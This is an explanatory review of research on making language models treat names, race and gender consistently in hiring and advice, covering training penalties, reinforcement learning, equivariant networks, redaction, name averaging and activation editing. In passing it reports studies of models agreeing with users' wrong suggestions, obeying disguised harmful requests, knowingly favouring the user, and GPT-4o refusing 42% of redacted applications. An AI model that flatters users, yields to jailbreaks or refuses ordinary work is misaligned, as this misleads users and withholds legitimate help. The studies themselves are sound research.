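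They tested the method on word embeddings, which represent each word by a single vector. After the swaps, words with strong gender associations formed much less distinct clusters, and the clustering measure fell by 58% for news text and 39% for Wikipedia. However, a classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words. In the news text, the link between men's names and careers, and between women's names and family, weakened only from 1.74 to 1.45 standard deviations. The links between gender and mathematics or science, which the researchers measured without names, weakened much more.

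The text also has to be balanced early in training. When An and Rudinger balanced the names in the text for BERT's extra training, the bias from its initial training remained.

The second idea was to penalise differences in a model's output. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, worked with software that detects toxic comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Let x be a comment with the correct label y, x′ the same comment with another identity word, f(x) the predicted probability and g(x) its log odds. Training then minimises:

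Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

The first sum is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions, and λ sets the weight of the second. In the example, the log odds are 3.9 and −3.9, so the pair adds a penalty of 7.8λ, which shrinks as the two predictions move closer together.

The researchers compared this method with adding swapped copies and with replacing every identity word by the same placeholder. The table shows the average difference between the predicted probabilities for the two versions of a non-toxic comment:

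| Method | Identity words used in training | Other identity words |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The penalty almost eliminated the difference for the 35 words used in training but hardly reduced it for other words. If names behave similarly, a developer who trains a model to treat Emily and Lakisha alike can't assume that the model will also treat Anne and Ebony alike.

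The penalty can also remove a distinction that matters. With the penalty, the software missed 83 toxic comments it had previously recognised and correctly identified only 20 new ones. In 27 of the 83, changing the group mentioned could change whether the comment was toxic. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not.

The third idea is that the right penalty depends on the causal structure, in particular on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. According to Demir and colleagues, Veitch and others showed this in 2021. It matters most when a developer has no counterfactual pairs and can compare only averages. Suppose reviewers choose a star rating before writing a review, and women give four stars on average and men three. Software that predicts every rating correctly will give women a higher average, even if it ignores gender.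 Penalizing the difference between the averages would make it less accurate, but penalizing only differences among reviews with the same rating would not. If readers instead assign the label after reading the text, penalizing the difference between the overall averages can be better.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training applies the idea of a penalty to chatbots by training a model to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms. Both start with a clean prompt and a version that adds an irrelevant cue, such as "I like answer A".

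The first form works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and developers then train it to give that same answer to the prompt with the cue. The second works on activations. Let h(t, l) be the activations for token t at layer l. Training minimises the average over tokens and layers of:

‖h(t, l) with the cue − h₀(t, l) without it‖²

Here h₀ comes from the model before this training. The comparison covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. In "I'm Lakisha. Which laptop should I buy?", these would be the tokens of the question.

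Before any training, the researchers tested whether activations mattered by copying them from a prompt without the user's wrong suggestion into one that contained it. This raised the share of cases in which the small model Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying them at a single layer raised it to only 65%. In the training experiments, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on activations and training on outputs reduced agreement with wrong suggestions about equally, but training on outputs was better at making models refuse disguised harmful requests.

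Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, extended the method to attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others, and to the intermediate values in the layers that process each token separately. They tested six kinds of failure, including the two that Irpan and colleagues had studied. Matching attention did best on one test of agreement with wrong suggestions. But when users repeatedly rejected a model's answers, all three methods that match internal values made its replies sound more distressed, while training on outputs almost eliminated the problem. The best place to enforce consistency therefore depends on the cue, and these results don't show which would work for names.

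Neither study tested names, and names raise two difficulties that the other cues don't. First, a prompt that includes the user's opinion has an obvious clean version, but if Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington get different answers, neither prompt is the clean one. A developer could use a version without a name, but the model may then assume a typical applicant, and training would copy whatever the model does under that assumption. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that consistency training can reinforce bad behaviour a model already has. Second, some answers, such as the invitation letter, have to contain the name.

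Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, avoid the need for a clean prompt. They put the same question in 4 to 15 formats, find the model's most common answer, and train the model to give that answer in every format. Agreement between formats rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points across 11 datasets. One could do the same with 15 names, but a model that rejected a good applicant under eight of them would learn to reject her under all 15.

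The gains may also be limited to material like the training data. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a thesis on paraphrased prompts, Sadrieh (2026) found that penalizing differing outputs made models consistent only on the kind of data they had trained on.

Of these experiments, *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) comes closest to a name swap. It replaced words such as "husband" and "alarm" in questions about cause and effect with X₂ and X₃. The small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 62.5% of the original questions correctly and 54.5% of the changed ones. After training on both versions, it answered 86.8% and 89.3% correctly, so the gap had disappeared on this kind of question. On CRASS, a set of questions it had not trained on, the gap fell only from 34 to about 25 points. Part of the remaining gap may be reasonable, because a word's meaning can help answer a question about an everyday situation.

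Yu also trained the model on both versions with no penalty for differing answers. This reduced the first gap from 8 points to 1, and across all 274 CRASS questions it worked better than training with the penalty. Training only on the original wording widened the first gap to 9.5 points. In this case, most of the improvement came from showing the model both versions with the correct answer. That method is harder to apply to hiring decisions, which have no agreed correct answer.

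### How reinforcement learning widens the gap

Reinforcement learning can train a model without correct answers, as long as a reward model scores its replies. Demir and colleagues studied how this kind of post-training affects a model's answers to counterfactual pairs, and how to change that effect. They used the 2,582 pairs described earlier, which differ in a word for race or gender rather than a name. For the main experiments, they trained only on pairs whose two answers should give the same advice.

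They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and first trained it on 10,000 conversations that mention no people. The resulting model treated the groups almost alike but wasn't very helpful. They then applied a standard method of reinforcement learning called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes 16 replies, the reward model scores them, and each reply gets the credit:

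(score − average score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Training makes replies with positive credit more probable and those with negative credit less probable. The scores improved, but the model also got better at telling users apart in ways that didn't help them. Its yes-or-no decisions differed more between groups, and it answered fewer questions correctly when they called for equal treatment. Its written replies also got worse on all four criteria the researchers used to judge invariance.

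The reward model was partly responsible. To show this, the researchers took replies that contained no words for the groups and had the reward model score each one twice, once with each prompt of a pair. The reply was identical, so only the prompt could change the score. The table shows how much higher the score was with the white or male prompt:

| | Replies written for the white or male prompt | Replies written for the Black or female prompt |
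|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 |

These numbers combine two effects. For race, the average of the two numbers, 0.24, is a general advantage for any reply to a white user. Half the difference between them, 0.09, is the bonus a reply gets when the prompt mentions the group it was written for.

The general advantage does no harm in GRPO, because raising the score of every reply to a prompt by 0.24 also raises their average by 0.24 and leaves each reply's credit unchanged. The bonus varies between replies to the same prompt, so it rewards the model for adapting its replies to the user's group, even where the group is irrelevant.

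### Four ways to compare the two answers

Ordinary GRPO never compares the replies to the two prompts of a pair. Demir and colleagues tried four ways of comparing them. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ replies to them, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. Here s swaps the words for the two groups instead of two names, so "She can call tomorrow" becomes "He can call tomorrow".

1. **Response matching** compares the model's probabilities for the next token under both prompts, at every step of a reply, and penalises any difference. This is strict, since it also penalises harmless differences such as "he" and "she".
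2. **Reward symmetrization** scores a reply under its own prompt and, after the exchange, under the other prompt. The reply gets the average, [r(x, y) + r(x′, s(y))] / 2. A reply that scores well for only one group loses credit, but unequal scores can still win. Scores of 10 and 2 average 6, which beats a reply that scores 5 for both.
3. **Reward expectation matching** compares the average score μ of the replies to x with the average score μ′ of the replies to x′. It minimises ½(μ − μ′)².
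4. **Transformed reward expectation matching** also compares averages, but scores both sets of replies under the same prompt.

The third method has a flaw that comes from how reward models learn from people's rankings. The scores only have to predict which of two replies to the same prompt people prefer:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If we add a constant c(x) to every score under the prompt x, it cancels in the brackets, so the training data can't determine what c(x) should be. Each prompt may have a different constant. The third method would then measure:

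[μ + c(x)] − [μ′ + c(x′)] = (μ − μ′) + [c(x) − c(x′)]

The last term has nothing to do with the quality of the replies. The fourth method removes it by taking the replies written for the other group, exchanging the words for the groups and scoring them under x as well. Write E for the average over replies. The difference under x is:

[E r(x, y) + c(x)] − [E r(x, s(y′)) + c(x)] = E r(x, y) − E r(x, s(y′))

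The constant cancels because both sets of scores contain it. The method makes the same comparison under x′ and minimises half the sum of the two squared differences.

Suppose the reward model adds 2 points to every reply to a man, whatever its quality. In the first row of the next table, the replies to women and men are equally good. In the second, the replies to men are better by 1 point, and in the third, the replies to women are better by 2 points.

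| Women's replies, female prompt | Men's replies, female prompt | Women's replies, male prompt | Men's replies, male prompt | Third method | Fourth method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | ½(5 − 7)² = 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | ½(5 − 8)² = 4.5 | ½(5 − 6)² + ½(8 − 7)² = 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 | ½(7 − 7)² = 0 | ½(7 − 5)² + ½(7 − 9)² = 4 |

The third method penalises equally good replies in the first row and misses a real difference in the last row. The fourth method's penalty is zero only when the replies are equally good.

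The bonus for replies that suit the group in the prompt does not cancel out, because it raises the women's replies under the female prompt and the men's replies under the male prompt. This leaves a difference that the training is designed to reduce.

To use the third method in GRPO, the researchers add a correction to each reply's credit:

correction = −α × (average of the other 15 replies − average for the other prompt) × (score − average of the other 15 replies)

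They set α to 0.1. Suppose a reply scores 8, the other replies to its prompt average 7, and those to the paired prompt average 5. The correction is −0.1 × (7 − 5) × (8 − 7) = −0.2. An above-average reply loses some credit if its prompt has the higher average and gains some if its prompt has the lower one. The fourth method adds two such corrections, one for the comparison under each prompt.

The gap can therefore close either because the worse replies improve or because the better ones get worse. Training discourages the second outcome because it also rewards high scores. Equal average scores also don't guarantee equal advice. If a model recommends nursing to women and engineering to men, and both recommendations score 7, the fourth method detects no difference.

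### Results and their limits

All five versions of the model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, scored similarly on new prompts that mention no people, so the corrections did little harm to general quality as measured by the reward model. The fourth method did best on invariance, which three other language models judged from replies to prompt pairs that the model had not trained on. They rated whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone would stay the same for the other group, and whether the reply commented on the user's group without being asked.

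In one pair of prompts, a user asks how to help a grandmother, who is either white or Black, find a Medicare plan. After ordinary GRPO, the model wrote that the Black grandmother needed "culturally competent, patient-centered support" and suggested searching for a special adviser for Black patients. With the fourth method, the model gave similar practical advice for both women, such as checking official websites and current costs.

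The other methods left different problems. The model trained with reward symmetrization explained both types of mortgage to a man who asked it to compare fixed and variable rates. It gave a woman the same explanation but added that women's lower incomes and career interruptions made a fixed rate safer for them. Such a remark may score well under both prompts, and averaging the scores would then not discourage it.

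All four methods only slowed the growth of the bias. With the third method, the gap in yes-or-no decisions, measured with Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios, still ended far above its starting level. A stronger correction (α = 0.2) reduced the gap further for the fourth method but also lowered the reward and the judges' ratings. When the researchers added prompts in which the user's group does matter, the fourth method kept the written replies to those prompts about as good as at the start. But the gap in yes-or-no decisions then grew as large as with ordinary GRPO, and the model correctly answered fewer of the questions that require different treatment.

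The second limit is that a model can pass a test with fixed answers and still fail in free text. Response matching did well on the yes-or-no decisions, but its written replies were much less consistent than those from the fourth method. When a white user asked how to save money, the model replied that race has no bearing on saving, but it referred a Black user to Black-led banks, charities and churches. Next-token probabilities were close at each step, but a long reply has hundreds of steps, and one inserted phrase can change the rest of the reply. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, even ordinary GRPO seemed to reduce bias.

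The three judges of the written replies agreed only modestly after correction for chance, and they rated each reply without seeing its counterpart. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise but not any bias that all three judges share. The experiment also covers only one small model, one reward model and two comparisons, Black with white and female with male.

It also does not establish that the methods work for names. BBQ includes questions that suggest a person's group through a name, but the results on it did not show a clear difference between the methods. The main results for Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios come from prompts that state race and gender. The word-swapping rules also don't change names, so a developer would have to extend them before training on names such as Emily and Lakisha. That looks feasible for a list of known names, and the argument about the constant would still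 hold. The warning about reward models is the result most likely to apply to names. Before training begins, a developer can score the same reply under many names to check whether training on the reward model's scores would lead the chatbot to treat those names differently.

### Networks that cannot tell symbols apart

The methods described so far encourage invariance but don't guarantee it. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li instead designed a network for logical formulas that is equivariant by construction.

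The network works on several versions of the input at once, one for each symbol. Take the formula "a and not b":

1. In the version for a, the network reads "this one and not another". In the version for b, it reads "another and not this one". The letters themselves have disappeared.
2. The network processes both versions with the same weights.
3. To relate the symbols to each other, it also averages the versions, but at each symbol's position it keeps the activations from that symbol's own version.
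4. For the output, the score for writing "a" comes from the version for a, and the score for "b" from the version for b. Scores for fixed words such as "not" are averages over the versions.

If we rename a to c and b to d, the network receives the same two versions as before, so it computes the same numbers and only attaches them to different letters. If the renaming swaps a and b, the versions change places, but their order doesn't affect the average. This is the core of Işık and Li's proof that the network is equivariant.

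The new network was tested on two tasks: finding values that make a formula true, and finding a sequence of events that satisfies a formula about time. In one experiment, the symbols in the training examples always appeared in the same order, which a network can mistake for a rule. On the first task, a standard network solved 41.6% of the test formulas and the new network solved 98.0%. Adding renamed examples to the standard network's training data raised its score to 93.9%, which is most of the gain, but this method doesn't guarantee that the network ignores names. The new network could also handle formulas with ten symbols after training on formulas with five.

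OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the formulas in the first task, more than the specialised network. But when the researchers renamed the symbols in five-symbol formulas, it gave a different solution almost every time. These solutions can all be correct, because many formulas are true for several combinations of values. The comparison also doesn't measure how often solutions change without renaming, so some of them might have changed anyway.

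The method that provides this guarantee takes longer as the number of symbols grows, though with ten symbols, processing each formula in the first task took only about 50% longer (5.1 milliseconds instead of 3.4). Işık and Li also converted networks already trained in the usual way. After five further rounds of training, accuracy on formulas with up to five symbols was 90.6% in the first task, compared with 95.6% before the conversion.

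People's names in ordinary text don't fit this scheme easily. Someone has to mark the interchangeable symbols in advance, which is simple in a formula but harder in a sentence, where Rose may be a flower and Mark a verb. Many names also span several tokens. Nearby pronouns or the rest of a résumé can still reveal the person's gender. The network also can't produce an interchangeable symbol that is absent from the input, so it couldn't invent a name for a character in a story.

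A chatbot needs to know some names. If it treated all names as interchangeable, it couldn't distinguish Donald Trump from John Green or explain how to pronounce Siobhan. A hiring system could mark only the applicant's name as interchangeable. The guarantee would cover that name, but not an email address that contains it in another form or membership of a Black alumni network.

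## Can a model be made to ignore names at the time of use?

Most employers who screen applicants with a language model use one that another company trained. They can't redesign or retrain it, but they control the prompt and can run the model several times. With a downloadable model, they can also alter its internal computations. This allows four methods of reducing a dependence on names:

| Method | What it guarantees | Model runs per decision | Access needed |
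|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore the name | Nothing | 1 | The prompt |
| Removing the name | The same probabilities for every name, if no trace of it remains | 1 | The prompt |
| Averaging over substitute names | The same, on the same condition | 1 per substitute | The prompt |
| Editing the activations | Nothing, though gaps between groups usually shrink | 1 | The model's internals |

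### Telling the model to ignore the name

An instruction costs only a few more words in the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues found in 2023 that instructions against discrimination worked well in their short yes-or-no scenarios. Karvonen and Marks, whose hiring prompts had more context, got worse results with four instructions:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a longer warning, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, that also forbids favouring disadvantaged groups
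- advice to check for hidden assumptions
- three paragraphs of fairness principles, which mention that a language model may favour one group with good intentions

The table shows by how many percentage points each model favoured Black over white candidates when the prompt included Meta's details:

| Model | Legal reminder | Longer warning | Hidden assumptions | Fairness principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
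| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |

The legal reminder left the smallest gap for GPT-4o and the largest for Claude. The longer warning worked much better than the others for Mistral but was the second worst for Gemini. Each figure is based on at most 120 résumés, so some of this variation may be chance. Still, an employer can't assume a wording that works with one model will work with another.

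*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested an explicit instruction to ignore names. The researchers had Claude convert 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, and five models then rated each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 women's and 12 men's first names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard the name, and not to infer gender from it, reduced this advantage by about 0.02 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.07 to an increase of 0.02, so the instruction probably removed less than half of the bias and may have removed none. The researchers tested only one wording of the instruction.

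### More equal answers, but not the blind ones

An instruction can also shift the answers for everyone. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with the answers the same models gave when the prompt didn't mention race or gender. They rewrote 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios because the original versions differed in more than the stated race and gender. One original scenario, about a 60-year-old woman who wanted to join the military, called her "elderly" when she was white and "young" when she was Black. The new prompts stated each person's race and gender and contained no names.

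Christian and Mazor measured the answers in logits, the token scores that a model turns into probabilities. At a temperature of one, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" equals the log odds:

z(yes) − z(no) = ln[P(yes) / P(no)]

If the difference is 0, both answers are equally likely. Adding 1 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7, which raises a probability of 50% to 73%. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the ones the models gave without information about race and gender:

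| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided without knowing them? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten scenario that omits them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

For the last row, the conversation contained both the original scenario and a version without race and gender, and the model had to judge only the second.

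GPT-4.1's answers moved by 3.85 logits even without an instruction, and every instruction increased that distance. A shift of about 4 logits can raise a probability from 50% to 98%, but it can also lower one from 99.97% to 98.4%, so these figures don't show how many decisions changed.

Yet the instructions generally made the answers for different groups more equal. Both models still favoured Black people under the first three instructions, and two of these did not reduce Qwen's preference for women. With the rewritten scenario, the researchers could no longer detect a consistent preference for any group.

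An instruction can narrow the gap between a model's answers for women and men while moving both further from its blind answer, the one it gives when the prompt omits gender. Suppose the log odds of a "yes" are 0 when gender is omitted, 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The gap is 2, and each answer is 1 away from the blind answer. If an instruction changes the log odds to 3.2 for the woman and 2.8 for the man, the gap falls to 0.4, but the average distance from the blind answer rises to 3. The two now get nearly equal treatment, but each has about a 95% probability of a "yes", compared with 50% when gender was omitted. Qwen's answers did become more positive on average under the first three instructions.

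An employer who cares only about the gap between groups might tolerate such a shift, but it changes how many people the system accepts. Averages also hide reversals. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits without an instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 logits when it had to estimate what it would have decided without knowing race and gender.

The blind prompts apparently contained no instruction, so part of the distance may be a reaction to the extra sentence. Adding the same instruction to the blind prompts would show how large that part is.

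### Removing the name

If software replaces every name with the same placeholder, the model can't respond to the name. Let r(x) be the prompt x after this redaction. If r removes every trace of the name, then r(x(n)) and r(x(m)) are the same text. For every answer y:

P(y | r(x(n))) = P(y | r(x(m)))

This satisfies the demanding definition of invariance, however biased the model is.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested redaction with an OpenAI filter that detects personal information. The filter found every name. In the four models whose results they could analyse, the women's advantage fell from 0.139 points to 0.004. This drop was inevitable because redaction made the prompts for women and men identical.

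Even so, 17% of these identical pairs received different scores at temperature zero. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, about four times the original bias. Equally qualified applicants therefore have the same chances after redaction, though their individual scores may still differ.

Redaction also led GPT-4o to refuse to rate 42% of the applications, so the researchers left the model out of this analysis. They attribute the refusals to its safety filter. Because a placeholder is unusual text, an employer has to check how the model reacts to it. In less standardised documents, redaction software may also miss the name in an email address or mistake half of "Morgan Stanley" for a person's name and delete it.

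### Clues that remain

Redacting names leaves other clues in place, such as the descriptive wording that affected salaries in the experiment by Keita and colleagues.

Tan and colleagues' nameless résumés listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women in Singapore. The researchers measured how well models recognised each group with the F1 score, which is lowered by both missed members and wrong guesses and is 1 if there are neither. Gemini 3 Flash could recognise ethnicity from languages alone, with a score of about 0.97. Recognising gender took several clues together. The score was 0.47 with languages alone and rose to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering as well and 0.98 with hobbies too.

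Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian clues generally did better than those with Malay and Indian ones. Some clues, such as membership of a robotics club, might legitimately suggest a skill. But the Chinese version also won most often in all four models tested on résumés that differed only in the stated language, even though none of the jobs required a particular language.

Deleting the languages would not be enough either. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, listed English as the only language in all 620 of their Australian résumés and varied only a passage about community work, activities and interests. Nine downloadable models guessed whether the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese, and were right 75.7% of the time overall. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the clues were faintest.

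However, as with the Chilean surnames, these clues hardly affected how the models assessed the applicants. When they scored each résumé against a job description, any general difference between minority and Anglo applicants was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. (Most models also shortlisted everyone, so the shortlists could not reveal a difference.)

The two studies disagree partly because they use different measures. One of Tan and colleagues' measures was how often a group's résumé got the highest score for a job. When applicants are equally qualified, a single point can decide which résumé comes first. Chen and Xiao tried the same measure but found it too imprecise, and the order of the groups varied between models. The clues and countries also differed, so neither result necessarily applies to another employer's applicants.

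Software can't blank out clues in ordinary prose the way it can blank out a separate field. An employer could delete every passage that might contain a clue, but that would also remove evidence about what an applicant can do.

### Asking a copy that knows less

A chatbot may need the name later in the conversation, for example to write the invitation letter. Christian and Mazor therefore gave models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves that sees nothing of the conversation. The model can leave out the person's race and gender, send the rest of the scenario, read the copy's answer and then give its own. The table shows how often the models used the tool:

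| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| What would you have decided without knowing them? | 8% | 35% |

Even with the most effective instruction, the models used the tool in only about a third of cases. Their redactions were also incomplete. Under the last two instructions, GPT-4.1 never stated race or gender in its prompts to the copy, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% and 18% of them. Qwen left such pronouns in 78% and 65%, and sometimes stated the person's race or gender outright. Some prompts omitted the question the copy was supposed to answer.

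To find out whether models would accept a blind answer, the researchers supplied correct redactions and the copy's answers themselves. If b is the probability that the copy answers "yes", the final probability is:

P(yes) = b × P(yes | copy answers yes) + (1 − b) × P(yes | copy answers no)

Since the copy isn't given the person's race or gender, b is the same for everyone, and a gap can arise only if the model overrides the copy more often for one group. Suppose b is 0.7 and the model accepts a "yes" 98% of the time for both women and men. If it overrides a "no" in 10% of cases for women and 4% for men, the final probability of a "yes" is 71.6% for women and 69.8% for men.

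In the race and gender scenarios, both models mostly accepted the copy's answer. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than without the intervention, and the researchers could no longer detect a preference for any group.

Christian and Mazor report override rates only for another test, in which the model had to take sides in 60 disputes between the user and someone else. The copy didn't know which of the two was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen, the rates were 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes favoured the user knowingly. But a model that merely combines the copy's answer with its own usual tendency to agree with the user would produce the same pattern.

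Employers can avoid overrides by having ordinary software redact the application and treating the copy's decision as final. A second prompt containing the real name can then produce the letter. This requires an extra run, and the name may still affect the letter's tone, but not the decision to invite the applicant.

### Averaging over substitute names

Instead of a placeholder, an employer could use a fixed pool of ordinary names, m₁ to m_K. The system replaces the applicant's name with each of them in turn and averages the results:

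P̄(yes | x(n)) = (1/K) Σₖ P(yes | x(mₖ))

The original name n doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the average is the same for every applicant with the same résumé. The model may still treat the names in the pool differently, but those differences affect everyone equally.

It may seem natural to include the applicant's own name in the average, but this breaks the guarantee. With K substitutes and the original, the gap between two applicants named n and n′ is:

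[P(yes | x(n)) − P(yes | x(n′))] / (K + 1)

In the earlier example, the probability of an interview was 0.95 for Emily Walsh and 0.55 for Lakisha Washington. Suppose 15 substitute names average 0.75. With her own name included, Emily's average is 0.7625 and Lakisha's is 0.7375. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 2.5, but an employer who interviews everyone above 0.75 would still invite only Emily. (It does no harm if Emily's name happens to be in a pool that the employer uses for everybody.)

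Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, include the original and still get an exact guarantee, because they average over a complete set of swaps. With two names, s exchanges them, and M(x) stands for the model's next-word probabilities. The new model is:

M′(x) = ½[M(x) + s(M(s(x)))]

The outer s restores the original names in the output. If we exchange the names in the input, the two terms change places and all the names in the output change with them:

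M′(s(x)) = ½[M(s(x)) + s(M(x))] = s(M′(x))

This is equivariance, so the method also works for text that has to contain the name. The original name does not bias the result because Emily and Lakisha both lead to the same two versions of the prompt. But the guarantee covers only names in the set, so covering an applicant called Siobhan would mean adding her name and running the model more times.

Basu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 with words for groups, such as "man" and "woman", and gendered pronouns. It reduced the differences between groups in the scores of a classifier that rates how respectfully a text describes someone, and it hardly changed the quality of the text. The small remaining differences came from the classifier, because texts generated for two groups with the same random draws were identical except for the swapped words. The researchers also proposed a version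 that applies the rule only to selected words, which gives up the guarantee for whole sentences. According to *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (2023), perfectly equivariant models have trouble with coreference, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to.

Ibrahim and colleagues used another closely related method on chest X-rays. They generated 16 versions of each image, for two sexes and eight ages, and averaged a classifier's predictions over them. In one experiment, decisions based on the original image and on the average differed in 6.9% of cases, even for a classifier that they hadn't deliberately biased. They used the averages to evaluate classifiers, not to make decisions about patients.

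Neither experiment used a pool of people's names, so the case for using one rests on the mathematics above, not on tests of hiring decisions. The main drawback is the number of runs. With 15 substitutes, 1,000 applications require 15,000 runs, and more if the employer can't read the probabilities and has to estimate them from repeated answers.

Two variants need less computation. The system can draw one name from the pool at random for each applicant. The probability of "yes" is still exactly the average, but two people with the same résumé may draw different names and get different answers. Giving everybody the same name removes this randomness, but the model's reaction to that name then affects every decision. If individual names' averages vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single name would typically shift everyone's chances by about 3 points, while an average over 15 names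 would be off by only about 0.8.

Averaging over a pool of names has the same weakness as redaction when other clues remain. The pronouns must also match each name, because a résumé that calls Michael "she" is unusual text. The method suits outputs that can be averaged, such as probabilities or scores, but it can't combine 15 finished letters.

### Editing the activations

The methods above change what the model reads. Karvonen and Marks instead changed its activations, so that the model can read the name but has less information about the race and gender the name suggests. For each of the two attributes, their method works as follows:

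1. Run the model on Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios. At each layer, average the activations over all tokens, separately for the two groups. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract r₋ from r₊, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation so that coordinates that always vary widely don't dominate. Rescale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
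4. While the model screens an applicant, shift the activations v of every token at every layer to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The earlier example with four names and two coordinates shows the effect. The average is (0.6, 0.8) for the women's names and (−0.6, −0.8) for the men's names. Both coordinates vary equally, so u is (0.6, 0.8), and the midpoint b is 0. Jennifer's activations change from (1.4, 0.2) to (0.8, −0.6), and Michael's change from (0.2, −1.4) to the same point. Ava and Liam both end up at (−0.8, 0.6). The model can no longer distinguish the women's names from the men's, but it can still distinguish the older names from the younger ones.

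Using the midpoint instead of zero matters when both groups lie far from zero. If their averages along u were 5 and 3, setting all positions to 0 would push the activations outside the model's usual range, while setting them to 4 would keep the activations within it. In early trials, setting the positions to zero damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

In a real model, the activations for two names still differ in other directions after the edit, and the model may represent gender in more than one direction. The method also applies the shifts for race and gender together, so if the two directions overlap, neither shift ends exactly at its midpoint. The edit therefore doesn't guarantee that the model treats the two names the same, so this has to be tested.

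In those tests, the edit typically reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. But these figures are averages over the four instructions. After the edit, Mistral favoured white candidates by 3.2 and 1.8 points with two of the instructions and Black candidates by 0.9 and 1.8 points with the others, so its average gap was 0.6 points. The next table therefore shows the largest gap with any single instruction, in percentage points, when the prompt included Meta's details. The last column shows the change in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

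| Model | Racial gap, before and after | Gender gap, before and after | Change in share accepted | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 3.5 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6 → 2.7 | 3.6 → 5.4 | +13.5 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 4.5 → 0.9 | 2.7 → 1.8 | +3.6 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small | 14.9 → 3.2 | 11.3 → 4.1 | −6.8 | −0.1 |

The racial gaps shrank in every model, but Gemma-3 12B's largest gender gap grew. General knowledge scores barely fell in two of the models but dropped 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B.

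The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. Mistral's racial gap closed because Black candidates' acceptance rate fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while white candidates' rate stayed at about 33%. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48.3% of white and 58.6% of Black candidates before the edit, and about 67% of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes primarily to the correction of bias. Bias correction can't fully explain Gemma's change, because the new rate is well above the earlier rate for Black candidates, whom the model had favoured. An employer who uses this method would have to choose the cutoff again.

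Only someone with access to a model's internals can edit its activations. Karvonen and Marks could do this with the four downloadable models, but only the providers of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini could do it with theirs. The study considered only two racial groups, Black and white, and two genders, male and female, so a name such as Min-jun might still affect a decision, as might the age or social class that a name suggests. It also compared groups, not individual names, so it is unclear whether changing Emily to Anne would still change an answer. The edit would do harm where a good answer depends on gender, as with some medical questions.

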